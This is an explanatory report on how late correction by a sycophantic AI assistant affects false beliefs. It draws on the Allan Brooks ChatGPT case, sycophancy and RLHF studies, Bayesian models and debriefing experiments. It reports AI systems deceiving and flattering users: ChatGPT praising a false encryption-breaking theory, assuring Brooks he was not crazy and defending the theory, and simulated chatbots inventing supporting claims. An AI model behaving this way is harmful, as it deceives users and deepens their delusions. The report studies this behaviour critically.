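# Does late correction by an AI assistant entrench or dislodge the beliefs it reinforced?

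## What late correction means and how it could turn out

Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to think through their work, their health and their private theories. Sometimes an assistant agrees with a user's false belief for days or weeks before telling them it is wrong, which this report calls late correction. The user might then drop the belief, keep it, or hold it more strongly than before.

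Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, went through the whole sequence in May 2025. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how he asked ChatGPT about the number pi and wondered whether numbers might change over time. Thirty-six messages later, ChatGPT was likening him to the most advanced thinkers in physics. It named the theory "chronoarithmics", told him that it broke modern encryption, and urged him to warn security agencies, which he did. Brooks repeatedly asked whether he was crazy, and each time ChatGPT told him no. By the time his older brother told him to snap out of it, Brooks trusted the chatbot more than his brother.

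On May 24 Brooks opened a new chat with Google's Gemini, described the discovery as a hypothetical, and asked for the odds that it was real. Gemini put them near zero. When he took this back to ChatGPT, it defended the theory. He passed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour before ChatGPT conceded that it was all fake and apologised.

That concession is a late correction, in which an assistant says a belief is wrong after repeatedly agreeing with it. It is less clear whether the concession changed Brooks's mind. In Milton's account, Gemini's answers had largely changed it before ChatGPT conceded.

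### Where the agreement comes from

Sycophancy, roughly as Anthropic defines it, is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true. Agreement alone is not sycophancy, since an assistant should tell a user with a sound theory that it is sound. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where the context called for the model to correct, qualify or resist.

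Training on human approval can make an assistant more likely to agree with its users. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a second model (a reward model) to predict those preferences, and adjust the assistant until its answers score well. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model can learn to favor agreement, and further training then amplifies that tendency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this mechanism.

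People do prefer sycophantic answers, at least sometimes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. In the user study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an assistant with an objective manner 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, OpenAI suspected that several changes had contributed, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

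Approval may not be the main cause of sycophancy, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at every stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models are small, and the largest commercial systems could differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the preference data and found that it favoured agreement only weakly, and often most strongly where agreement was appropriate. A developer who stopped training on approval would probably still have a fairly sycophantic assistant.

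### A scale for the outcomes

Suppose a user rates a false theory at 50 on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Weeks of agreement from an AI assistant raise the rating to 80. Then the assistant tells the user the theory is wrong.

| Belief after the correction | Share of the 30-point lift removed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | −33% | Entrenched |
| 80 | 0% | No effect |
| 62 | 60% | Partly corrected |
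| 50 | 100% | Dislodged |
| 40 | 133% | Dislodged, and below the start |

A late correction entrenches a belief if it leaves the belief stronger than it was just before the correction. It dislodges the belief if it brings it down to, or below, its level before the assistant began to agree. The middle column divides the fall in belief after the correction by the rise before it: (80 − belief after) / (80 − 50).

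"Entrench" and "dislodge" have different baselines. A user who ends at 62 believes the theory more than at the outset, but the correction partly worked. Calling that result entrenchment would attribute the effect of the praise to the correction. Researchers who want to place a result on this scale need to measure belief before the agreement, after it, and after the correction. Ideally, they also need a group that hears the agreement but no correction, because a belief at 80 might fall to 70 on its own in two weeks.

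Averages can mislead here too. If six users in ten fall to 50 and the other four stay at 80, the average of 62 looks like partial correction, although no user was partly corrected. An average effect of zero could likewise hide some people who gave up the belief and others who came to hold it more strongly.

Points near the top of the scale also matter more than they seem to. A drop from 99 to 95 raises the user's doubt from one chance in a hundred to one in twenty. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) start their simulated user at 50% and treat 99% as the level at which a person might act dangerously on a false belief.

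Experiments, including *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), show that agreement raises confidence. Outside the laboratory the rise can be extreme. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes 19 real conversations that researchers examined for delusional spirals, long exchanges in which user and chatbot each strengthen the other's false belief. Correction can lower confidence just as sharply. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for it, then with a second instance that rebutted the false claims. One participant, initially unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, went from 49 to 99 after the first conversation and to 10 after the second. The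 correction removed 178% of the increase, leaving the participant's belief weaker than before the experiment. The researchers picked that participant as an illustration, and the persuasion had lasted one conversation.

### Belief, trust and what the user does next

A correction can change what the user believes, how much the user trusts the assistant, and what the user does afterward. These often change independently. When Brooks's brother told him he was having delusions, Brooks still believed in the theory but began to play it down in front of his brother, so an observer could have thought the correction had worked.

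In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) measured belief and trust separately in an experiment with 120 people. A friendly chatbot called Drew made small talk, stated a common health error (for example, that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron), and chatted some more. Drew then corrected the error itself for a third of the participants, while an expert chatbot or a web page corrected it for the rest. Belief in the error fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the groups. But trust in Drew was higher when Drew had made the correction (5.59 out of 7) than when another source had (about 4.8).

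Drew got one fact about spinach wrong in a session of about fifteen minutes. It had not spent three weeks praising a participant's own theory, and no one's reputation depended on the fact. More trust is also not always better. A user whose assistant has called nonsense brilliant for three weeks has good reason to trust it less, and if a correction doesn't reduce that trust, the user may still be vulnerable to the next round of praise.

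Beliefs can also change without much change in actions. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, a model that argued for a conspiracy theory raised participants' belief in it but had little effect on the mock social media posts they then wrote. Brooks's belief, opinion of ChatGPT and actions all changed. He stopped believing, called ChatGPT dangerous, complained to OpenAI and later sued. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he said the experience was the most traumatic thing in his life.

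### Who does the correcting

In the simplest case, the assistant corrects itself in the same conversation, as ChatGPT did when it finally apologised to Brooks. Its earlier praise is still in the chat, so the user can scroll up and compare it with the correction.

Companies replace their models every few months, so a user who reopens an old conversation may get an answer from a model that wrote none of the earlier replies. Anthropic imitates this with a prefill test. It took real conversations with older Claude models and had newer ones continue from the middle, reading the earlier replies as their own. According to Anthropic, a model tends to stay consistent with the conversation it is given, which makes it harder to change direction. The user may not know that the model was replaced, and would then see a correction as the same assistant changing its mind.

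The correction can also come from another assistant or from a person. An outsider has no earlier praise to explain away, but can still fail to change the user's mind, as Brooks's brother did. A second assistant is also only as independent as the question the user asks it. Some days before Brooks asked Gemini the neutral question, he had put the theory to it in leading terms, and it answered that such a discovery would be the work of an almost unprecedented mind.

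Evidence about one corrector does not automatically apply to another. Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them and then began a separate corrective conversation. This differs considerably from an assistant reversing itself at message 400 of the same conversation in which it reinforced the belief.

### What the assistant has in front of it

The model works from a text that the software sends it anew at each turn, even though the chat feels continuous to the user. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that this text contains the conversation history (all earlier messages from both sides) and the new message. The model's reply then joins the history for the next turn. The context window is the most text the model can refer to at once, including the reply it is writing. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and current Claude models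 take up to a million. When a conversation outgrows the window, the service may summarise or drop the older parts.

When an assistant corrects a user, its own weeks of praise are usually part of the material it is working from. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) relays remarks by Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, that chatbots in long conversations can have difficulty recognising that they have wandered into absurd territory and changing course. If a summary has replaced the early messages, the model may no longer have the exact claims it should take back.

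Memory carries information from one chat into another. In the systems that *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests, software extracts short snippets from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones later, and inserts them into the context of a new chat. ChatGPT can draw on past chats and on separately stored memories. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. A user who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT that is unaffected by memory has to choose a temporary chat and switch personalisation off. A correction in one chat could also leave a stored note about the user's "discovery" in place and available in the next chat.

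Such notes can affect how agreeable a model is. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chats from 38 people and asked five models from 2025 for personal advice with and without that background. Profiles distilled from the chats were associated with the largest increases in over-agreeable advice for three of the models, up to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. In the newer tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which covered 14 models, a matching user profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Long analytical text unrelated to the user lowered it slightly, so length alone does not seem to explain the increase.

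### Two questions and little direct evidence

How does a late correction affect the user's belief, trust and conduct, and how should an assistant make one? The answers could conflict. For example, the wording that best dislodges a belief might also be the most distressing to read.

Researchers have barely tested either question on people whose beliefs an AI reinforced for weeks. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve a study that built up a delusion for three weeks to see how well it could be corrected. Costello and colleagues, like Sen and Lee, corrected everyone they had misled before the participants left, so nobody knows how those beliefs would have fared without a correction. Brooks and others like him did experience weeks of agreement, but no one was collecting ratings of their beliefs during that time.

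Other fields have studied parts of the problem. A formal model can be used to derive what a reasonable user should conclude when an agreeable source changes its position. Psychologists have given people false evidence and then told them it was worthless, misinformation researchers have measured how corrections affect belief in false claims, and sociologists have followed groups that predicted an event for a date that passed without it. The psychologists' experiments are closest in structure because the same experimenter supplies and withdraws the false evidence, though usually within an hour.

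## What a reasonable user should infer when an agreeable assistant changes its mind

How much a late correction should change a user's belief depends on how strong the user thinks the assistant's statements are as evidence. A probability calculation short enough to do by hand gives the size of the change.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 75% is 3 to 1, and 99% is 99 to 1.

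Evidence changes the odds by multiplication. The user estimates how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false, then divides one by the other. The result is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says what to do with it:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises confidence in a belief, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. A smoke alarm that always goes off when there is a fire, but also whenever someone cooks, has a ratio of 1, so even a loud alarm is no evidence of a fire.

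### Three agreements and one contradiction

Suppose a user has a theory and no idea whether it is right, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The assistant says "true" three times, then "false" the fourth.

A trusting user thinks the assistant says "true" 90% of the time when a claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false. Each agreement multiplies the user's odds that the theory is right by 9, so three agreements raise them from even to 729 to 1. When the assistant then says plainly that the theory is wrong, the odds are divided by 9, which leaves 81 to 1, or 98.8%. The user is still nearly certain of the theory and has made no mistake in reasoning.

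Suppose a user knows that an agreeable assistant says "true" to 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones. Each agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 1.125, so three raise even odds to about 1.42 to 1. The assistant says "false" to 10% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so if it then contradicts itself, the odds halve to 0.71 to 1, or a 42% chance that the claim is true. One contradiction outweighs five agreements because the assistant so rarely disagrees.

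A third user trusted the assistant's earlier agreement but thinks the company has since added a filter that makes the assistant reject all such theories, true or false. For this user, the contradiction has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives them no reason to change their belief.

| User's view of the assistant | After three agreements | After the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 729 to 1 (99.9%) | 81 to 1 (98.8%) |
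| Agrees with almost everything | 1.42 to 1 (59%) | 0.71 to 1 (42%) |
| Usually right before, filtered now | 729 to 1 (99.9%) | 729 to 1 (99.9%) |

For the trusting user, the correction removed about 2% of the lift that the agreement had produced.

### Contradicting and withdrawing

An assistant that contradicts says the claim is false. An assistant that withdraws says its earlier agreement was never evidence for the claim.

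A trusting user treats a contradiction, such as "your theory is wrong", as one more opinion, which cancels one earlier agreement. After three hundred agreements, the user would need three hundred contradictions to get back to even odds. A single withdrawal, such as "I would have agreed with you whatever you had said", has the same effect because it shows that the earlier agreements were not evidence. Each factor of 9 becomes a factor of 1, and the odds return to 1 to 1.

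A withdrawal should lower the user's confidence only to the extent that the user believes it. Someone who gives the withdrawal a 50% chance of being accurate should end up about 75% confident, halfway between 50% and 99.9%. That is still far below the 98.8% that remains after a contradiction.

If an assistant only withdraws its agreement, it returns the user to where they stood before it agreed. This dislodges the belief but gives the user no reason to think the theory false. An assistant that has such a reason should also contradict the theory. Process debriefing, a method psychologists use, also explains how beliefs outlive their evidence.

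### Where the example simplifies

The example treats the three agreements as independent, but one model gave all three, probably with its earlier answers in its context. If the second and third merely repeated the first, most of the trusting user's certainty came from counting the same opinion three times. Counted once, that opinion gives odds of 9 to 1, and a single fresh contradiction would bring them back to even.

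New examples from the assistant may not help. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* considers an assistant that picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis. A user who treats them as a fair sample of the world will update on them correctly and become more confident, but get no closer to the truth, because nothing has tested the hypothesis since the user first formed it.

Real assistants also give reasons. If the assistant points out that the fourth line of a proof divides by zero, the user can check that line. That evidence has its own likelihood ratio, which depends much less on whether the user trusts the assistant.

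### A simulated user who reasons perfectly

Chandra and colleagues simulated long conversations between a chatbot and a user who follows Bayes' rule exactly. Each conversation is about a claim that is either true or false, such as "vaccines are safe," and the user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it's true.

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
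2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of data, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. With a probability called the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

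With these numbers, each report multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5. Twelve more reports for the false belief than against it raise the user's confidence in it above 99%, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at each of eleven sycophancy rates, from 0 to 1.

Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but they were significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of just 0.1, and at a rate of 1 half of the simulated users spiralled. At that rate the chatbot always endorsed the user's opinion, so the opinion the user happened to voice first decided the outcome. The chatbot had no goal of persuading users of any particular view. As a rough guide to real systems, the researchers cite a 2025 measurement that found sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% across leading models.

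A chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every rate above zero. False information was therefore only part of the problem. The rest came from a loop in which the user's opinion shaped the chatbot's reply and the reply shaped the user's next opinion.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the number of spirals but did not end them, since it could still choose which truths to report. Warning the user also made spirals much rarer. A warned user starts out not knowing how sycophantic the chatbot is and estimates this during the conversation. At sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. From 0.6 upward they declined, because the flattery was obvious enough for the user to discount it and keep their belief near 50%.

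Chandra and colleagues found that a sycophantic assistant that stated only facts misled warned users more often than one that lied. They suspect that users find it harder to notice when facts are selected than when they are invented. If so, an assistant that praised a theory by citing real facts can't fully withdraw the praise just by rechecking those facts, and also has to supply the ones it left out.

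The chatbot in this model reinforces beliefs but never retracts anything. With the same numbers, though, we can calculate how one contradiction would affect a trusting user who had just crossed the threshold. The user's confidence would fall from 99.2% to 98.9%, or from odds of about 130 to 1 to about 86 to 1. The user would almost certainly voice the same opinion in the next round, and one sycophantic reply would undo the correction.

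### What happens if the flattery resumes

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes this loop with equations from physics. It measures belief as the logarithm of the odds and represents it as a ball in a landscape. Without a chatbot, the ball rolls back to wherever the user's own leanings put it. The chatbot's echo pushes it away from there. The strength of the push is how much the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user likes flattery.

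If the chatbot's echoing is weak, the user's belief still returns to where it started. Above a critical strength, belief can settle at either of two levels, one delusional and one realistic, with a tipping point between them. For a user with no initial leaning and echoing at twice the critical strength, the equation puts the delusional level at about 90% belief and the tipping point at 50%. If a correction brought this user down to 60%, the belief would climb back to about 90% once the chatbot resumed echoing.

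Ghosh and colleagues find that strong, authentic outside evidence can dislodge a belief the assistant has reinforced. They do not model a retraction by the assistant. Their equation implies that the belief would fade on its own if the assistant permanently stopped echoing it, but this follows from their assumption that beliefs return to where they started. The experiments on belief perseverance test that assumption on people.

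The same researchers propose a test for sycophancy. The user opens several separate chats, leans slightly toward the theory in some and slightly against it in others, and sees whether the assistant supports both sides. If an assistant withdraws its support and says "I would have agreed with anything", the user could check that claim with the same test in ten minutes.

Some evidence for the loop comes from outside simulations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses real chat logs in which 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. The simulations would predict this result, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots changed anyone's mind.

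### When a correction costs trust instead of belief

When an assistant contradicts a theory it had supported, there are at least two possible explanations. The theory may be wrong, or something may have happened to the assistant. A reasonable user weighs each explanation by how plausible it seemed beforehand.

Suppose the trusting user thinks there is a 10% chance that the company now makes the assistant deny all theories of this kind. The same contradiction then affects the user's belief very differently depending on whether it comes early or late.

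| When the assistant contradicts | Belief in the theory | Suspicion of a filter |
|---|---|---|
| At the outset | 50% → 17% | 10% → 18% |
| After three agreements | 99.9% → 99.3% | 10% → 52% |

If the assistant corrects the user at the outset, the user mostly gives up the theory. After three agreements, the user is so confident in the theory that a broken assistant seems a more likely explanation for the correction, so the user mainly loses trust in the assistant.

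Even so, the belief went down slightly. The contradiction would entrench it only if the user thought a contradiction was more likely when the theory was true than when it was false. Someone who believes they have broken modern encryption might think this, because they could expect the authorities to suppress a real discovery and ignore a bogus one. If that user puts the chance of a contradiction at 60% for a real discovery and 30% for a bogus one, the contradiction doubles their odds that the discovery is real.

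*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that this can be valid reasoning. If two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, the evidence must move them in the same direction. They can move apart when the meaning of the evidence depends on something else they disagree about. In one of the paper's examples, two spectators briefly see an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is ahead. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they reach opposite conclusions about who is the stronger player.

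Jern and colleagues apply this to an experiment Batson published in 1975. Christians and sceptics read a story in which church leaders covered up evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. The less religious readers became less certain of their religious beliefs, while the more religious became more certain. Batson suspected a defensive reaction. Jern and colleagues point out that believers may expect the world to challenge a true faith, in which case a challenge is mild evidence that the faith is true. With the probabilities they chose for illustration, a believer's confidence rises from 82% to 87% and a sceptic's falls from 18% to 14%. Someone who distrusts climate scientists could similarly take their near-unanimity as a sign of collusion.

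The researchers do not claim that Batson's readers reasoned this way. To test whether people can, they gave 417 participants background information about a patient's possible diseases and then two conflicting test results. In one group, the background information meant that a Bayesian should become more certain of the first diagnosis. When participants also had to choose which test was more believable, 43% of that group became more certain, compared with 22% of a control group. Without that prompt, the most common response in the group was to become less certain. The researchers call this "qualified support" for their account, which seems about right.

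### Why the user can't count everything as support

A user who holds the suppression theory may not notice that it makes the assistant's earlier agreement evidence against the discovery. The assistant either denies the discovery or doesn't, so the two probabilities add up to 100%. If a denial is 60% likely when the discovery is real and 30% likely when it is bogus, then continued agreement is 40% likely when it is real and 70% likely when it is bogus. On those assumptions, each day of agreement should have made the user less confident.

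A user who became more confident when the assistant agreed, and more confident still when it contradicted them, must think the assistant changed in between. If it was unreliable all along, its praise was no better evidence than its correction. Such a change is possible, since companies do replace and adjust their models. But the user's whole case now depends on it, and the user can test it by putting the theory neutrally to another company's model, as Brooks eventually did.

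*Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) states that a standard Bayesian's present opinion must match their best estimate of their future rational opinion. Someone who can already predict that they will be surer next month, whatever the assistant says, breaks this rule. Dorst argues that people's opinions do drift predictably and that this can be rational, but his argument requires giving up standard Bayesian assumptions. Under those assumptions, a correction can entrench a belief only if the user could not have predicted that it would.

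### How closely people follow the arithmetic

*Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Madsen, Desai and Pilditch, 2019) tested a situation close to late correction, in which one source makes a claim and then retracts it. The 101 participants read short news reports, including one about a car accident in which a police officer's statement suggested that the driver was at fault. Some participants later read a retraction from the same source, while others read one from a different source.

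The researchers asked participants how likely reliable and unreliable sources would be to make such statements, and built a Bayesian model from the answers. In the model, the retraction reduced the source's perceived reliability but left belief in the claim above its starting level. That would be a partial correction, well short of entrenchment. Participants also rated the source as less reliable, but they lowered their belief in the claim further than the model prescribed, to below its estimated starting level. The retracted claim still had some influence on their answers to questions about the story, though.

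Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025), in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, used a more charged subject. They told 200 Americans that a prosecutor had accused a politician of taking a bribe, and later that another prosecutor had said the bribe never happened. Belief in the bribe rose by about 8 points and then returned to its starting level, whether or not the participant and the politician belonged to the same party. A Bayesian model built from participants' own assumptions roughly predicted these changes, though participants updated more cautiously than the model.

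So people in these experiments gave up a corrected claim at least as readily as the arithmetic required. But they had heard the claim only once or twice, and none of them had invented it. There is also reason to doubt that people who keep relying on a corrected claim have worked out that they should. In *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (2020), many participants accepted assumptions that make it rational to keep relying on a retracted claim, but very few carried out the full update those assumptions required.

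## Experiments in which the basis of a belief is withdrawn

Most readers can stop believing a false news report about a careless driver, since nothing in their own lives depends on it. A user whose assistant has praised their theory for weeks has to give up a belief about themselves as well as the theory. Psychologists have studied people's beliefs about themselves since the 1970s by giving them a false result about their own ability and then admitting that the result was made up.

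### The suicide-note experiments

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two such experiments, one with 60 high school students and one with 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, a task the experimenter presented as a test of social sensitivity and empathy. Few people know how good they are at this, so participants had little besides their scores by which to judge their ability.

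Changing Minds' *Belief Perseverance* describes an experiment in which participants received scores unrelated to their answers. A third were told that they had been right 24 times out of 25, a third 17 times and a third 10 times. In a later debriefing, the experimenter told them that the scores were random and that the researchers had set them in advance.

*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) reports that participants understood and accepted that their scores were false. Yet those given high scores still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those given low scores. Psychologists call it belief perseverance when a belief survives after the evidence that produced it turns out to be worthless.

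The researchers compared people who had heard good news with people who had heard bad news, and the debriefing did not close the gap between the two groups. This perseverance is a failure to dislodge the belief rather than evidence of entrenchment. To show entrenchment, the researchers would have had to find that the debriefing widened the gap, and they did not report that.

They also compared two ways of debriefing. An outcome debriefing tells people that the evidence was false, and a process debriefing also explains how beliefs can persist after people learn this. The false score still had a substantial effect after an outcome debriefing, but a process debriefing generally removed participants' mistaken views of themselves.

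### Is it vanity?

Participants held on to their results whether their scores were high or low. High scorers may have done so because people like being told they are perceptive, but that wouldn't explain the low scorers, since few people want to believe that they are bad at understanding others.

In the second experiment, observers watched each participant do the task and overheard the debriefing. Miketta (2018), in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, notes that the observers' impressions of the participant survived the debriefing just as well as the participant's own. The observers had no self-esteem at stake, so vanity can't fully explain why these impressions persisted.

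Miketta reviews a later experiment that separated false feedback about success from false feedback about failure. After the researchers retracted a false success, the people who had received the feedback and those who had only observed it held on to it equally. After they retracted a false failure, recipients held on to it less than observers did. Recipients therefore seem better than observers at discarding undeserved criticism, but no better at discarding undeserved praise, such as an assistant calling a user a genius.

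### Reasons that people make up for themselves

Suppose an experimenter tells a student that she scored unusually well at spotting real suicide notes. She might remember that friends confide in her, or that she guessed a cousin was unhappy before anyone else did. When the experimenter withdraws the score, she still has those memories, and they still seem to support the same conclusion.

Anderson and colleagues tested this idea with a question that mattered much less to the participants, whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters. They gave 70 Stanford undergraduates, except those in a control group, two short case studies, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one, with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half of these students and the cautious one for the other half. The students then wrote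 a page explaining the relationship they had found.

Two thirds of them next read in a debriefing that the cases contained invented information, that other students had received cases pointing the opposite way, and that the researchers did not know the true relationship. The researchers then asked everyone how often successful and failed firefighters would choose the risky option on five new questions.

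Without a debriefing, students who had read about the bold success expected successful firefighters to choose the risky option 42 percentage points more often than unsuccessful ones. Those who had read about the cautious success expected successful firefighters to choose it 11 points less often. After the debriefing, the figures were 32 points more and 5.5 points less. The gap between the two groups was therefore 53 points without the debriefing and 37 after it, so about 70% of it remained. Across all measures combined, the researchers could not distinguish the reduction from chance.

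Students in the control group, who had seen no cases, expected a difference of 19 points. If a withdrawal worked as the odds calculation implies it should, both debriefed groups would have returned to about 19.

In a second experiment, with usable data from 60 students, the researchers asked only some of the students to write an explanation. This time, they said in the debriefing that they had invented both cases entirely.

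| Group | Read about a bold success | Read about a cautious success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debriefing, no written explanation | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Debriefing after a written explanation | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Debriefing, no written explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

Relative to the first row of the table, the debriefing removed 55% of the gap among students who had written nothing and 16% among those who had written a page. On the other two measures, it removed 52% and 85% for the first group, and 33% and 27% for the second. Each cell contains only ten people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the debriefing removed less of the gap among students who had written a page on all three measures.

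Nobody in the first row wrote an explanation, so it is unknown how strongly those who did write one believed in the relationship just before the debriefing. Writing might have made the belief more resistant to correction, or it might have strengthened the belief beforehand. The result for a user is similar either way, since more of the false belief remains.

The kind of explanation students gave also seemed to matter. In the first experiment, some described a general cause, such as a good firefighter having to brave danger to save people. Others only pointed out that the successful man had picked more of the risky answers. Those who gave a general cause kept more of their belief after the debriefing. In the second experiment, this link was weaker and could have been due to chance.

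In interviews afterwards, these students could describe the correction accurately, and none suspected a second trick. They thought that the relationship was true and that the two invented cases had little to do with it. One student who had read cases linking boldness to success worried that the other half of the study would fail, because "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

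Anderson and colleagues concede that keeping a belief after learning that the cases behind it were invented need not be unreasonable. An invented case can draw someone's attention to a real cause, which remains worth considering after the case is withdrawn. But the researchers had assigned the cases at random, and students became about equally confident of opposite conclusions. Reasons for either conclusion were easy to think up, so the students should have been more suspicious of their own.

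Based on that point, the researchers suggested asking people, after the debriefing, to explain why the opposite might be true, so that they have an alternative to the original explanation. They proposed testing this remedy but did not do so in these experiments.

### What the correction has to cover

A participant who learns that her score was random could still think that the test measures empathy and that she probably did well on it. McFarland, Cheam and Buehler (2007) tried discrediting the test as well as the score. Participants who were told only that the score was false were still influenced by it, but those who were also told that the test was bogus were not. *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) groups this with other debriefings that go further than the standard version and tend to work better.

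An assistant's corrections could differ in the same way. "Your proof isn't the breakthrough I said it was" retracts a score. "I never had a way of judging whether your proof was a breakthrough" discredits the test, and leaves the user less room to think the assistant was right about their talent and wrong only about this proof.

Warning people in advance that feedback is false may not be enough to stop it from affecting their beliefs. Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff (1985) told people before they received any feedback that it would be false, but it still affected how they later judged their own ability. The simulated users in the work of Chandra and colleagues made much better use of a warning, but they followed Bayes' rule exactly. A standing notice under the chat box that the assistant can make mistakes is vaguer than the 1985 warning, which was about specific feedback that people were about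 to receive.

Greenspan and Loftus tested how specific a correction needs to be. They showed students a 45-second video in which a thief steals a wallet and a woman in a grey jacket shouts at a man. Leading questions then suggested that the thief had taken a camera and that the jacket was red. In the first study, of 373 people, they told the misled students that the questions had contained false information. About five days later, 75% of the students who had accepted the red jacket still reported it, and 63% still reported the camera.

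In a second study of 439 people, the researchers added a longer debriefing. It explained how memory errors arise, described their consequences for eyewitness testimony, and reassured students that such errors are normal. It also identified the camera as a false detail but deliberately didn't mention the jacket. The figures below were collected about a week later from students who had at first accepted the false detail.

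| Debriefing | Still reported the camera | Still reported the red jacket |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 77% |
| Typical | 65% | 78% |
| Longer, naming only the camera | 18% | 74% |

The same students received the same explanation, and it corrected only the detail it named. This is slightly at odds with the success of process debriefing in 1975. But students in the suicide-note study had a single false score to forget, so they knew what the explanation applied to. Students in the video study had to work out which of their memories were wrong, and they mostly didn't.

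After hundreds of messages, a user has far more than two claims to sort through. If the assistant then says "I have been too agreeable in this conversation", that is close to a typical debriefing. The user learns that something was false, but not which claims.

### When a correction does work

Some recent debriefings have worked well, including on beliefs that people had built up over a long time. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) followed 123 people who took part in a study of false childhood memories. A relative, usually the participant's mother, supplied true stories from when the participant was about five. The researchers added an invented one about getting lost in a shopping centre, which included real details such as the family's usual shops.

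Participants wrote down what they remembered, then discussed the events in two video interviews one to two weeks apart. The interviewers were friendly and kept asking for more detail. By the end, 14% said they remembered getting lost, and another 52% said they believed it had happened but didn't remember it.

The interviewer then told them plainly that the research team, not their relative, had made up the story, and explained why. Immediately afterwards, 6.8% believed it. Three days later, 8% of the 101 people who answered a follow-up survey believed it. A different researcher sent the survey to reduce any pressure to please the interviewer. The 6.8% includes people who had earlier claimed a memory, whom the 52% leaves out, so the comparison slightly understates the fall.

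Memories faded more slowly than beliefs. Right after the debriefing, 11% of participants still said they remembered the event, though most of them no longer believed it had happened. One of the few who still believed it thought the interviews themselves might be the reason, saying "we've spent so much time talking about this memory". This explanation fits the firefighter results, though here beliefs strengthened by the effort of remembering rarely survived the correction.

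Of all the debriefing studies, this one looks most like a long chat with an AI assistant, because a friendly partner encourages someone to elaborate on a falsehood over a period of weeks and then retracts it. The study also gives reason not to assume that weeks of elaboration make a belief permanent. However, the interviewer could offer something close to proof. The story had seemed true because it apparently came from the participant's mother, and the researchers could say that she had never told it.

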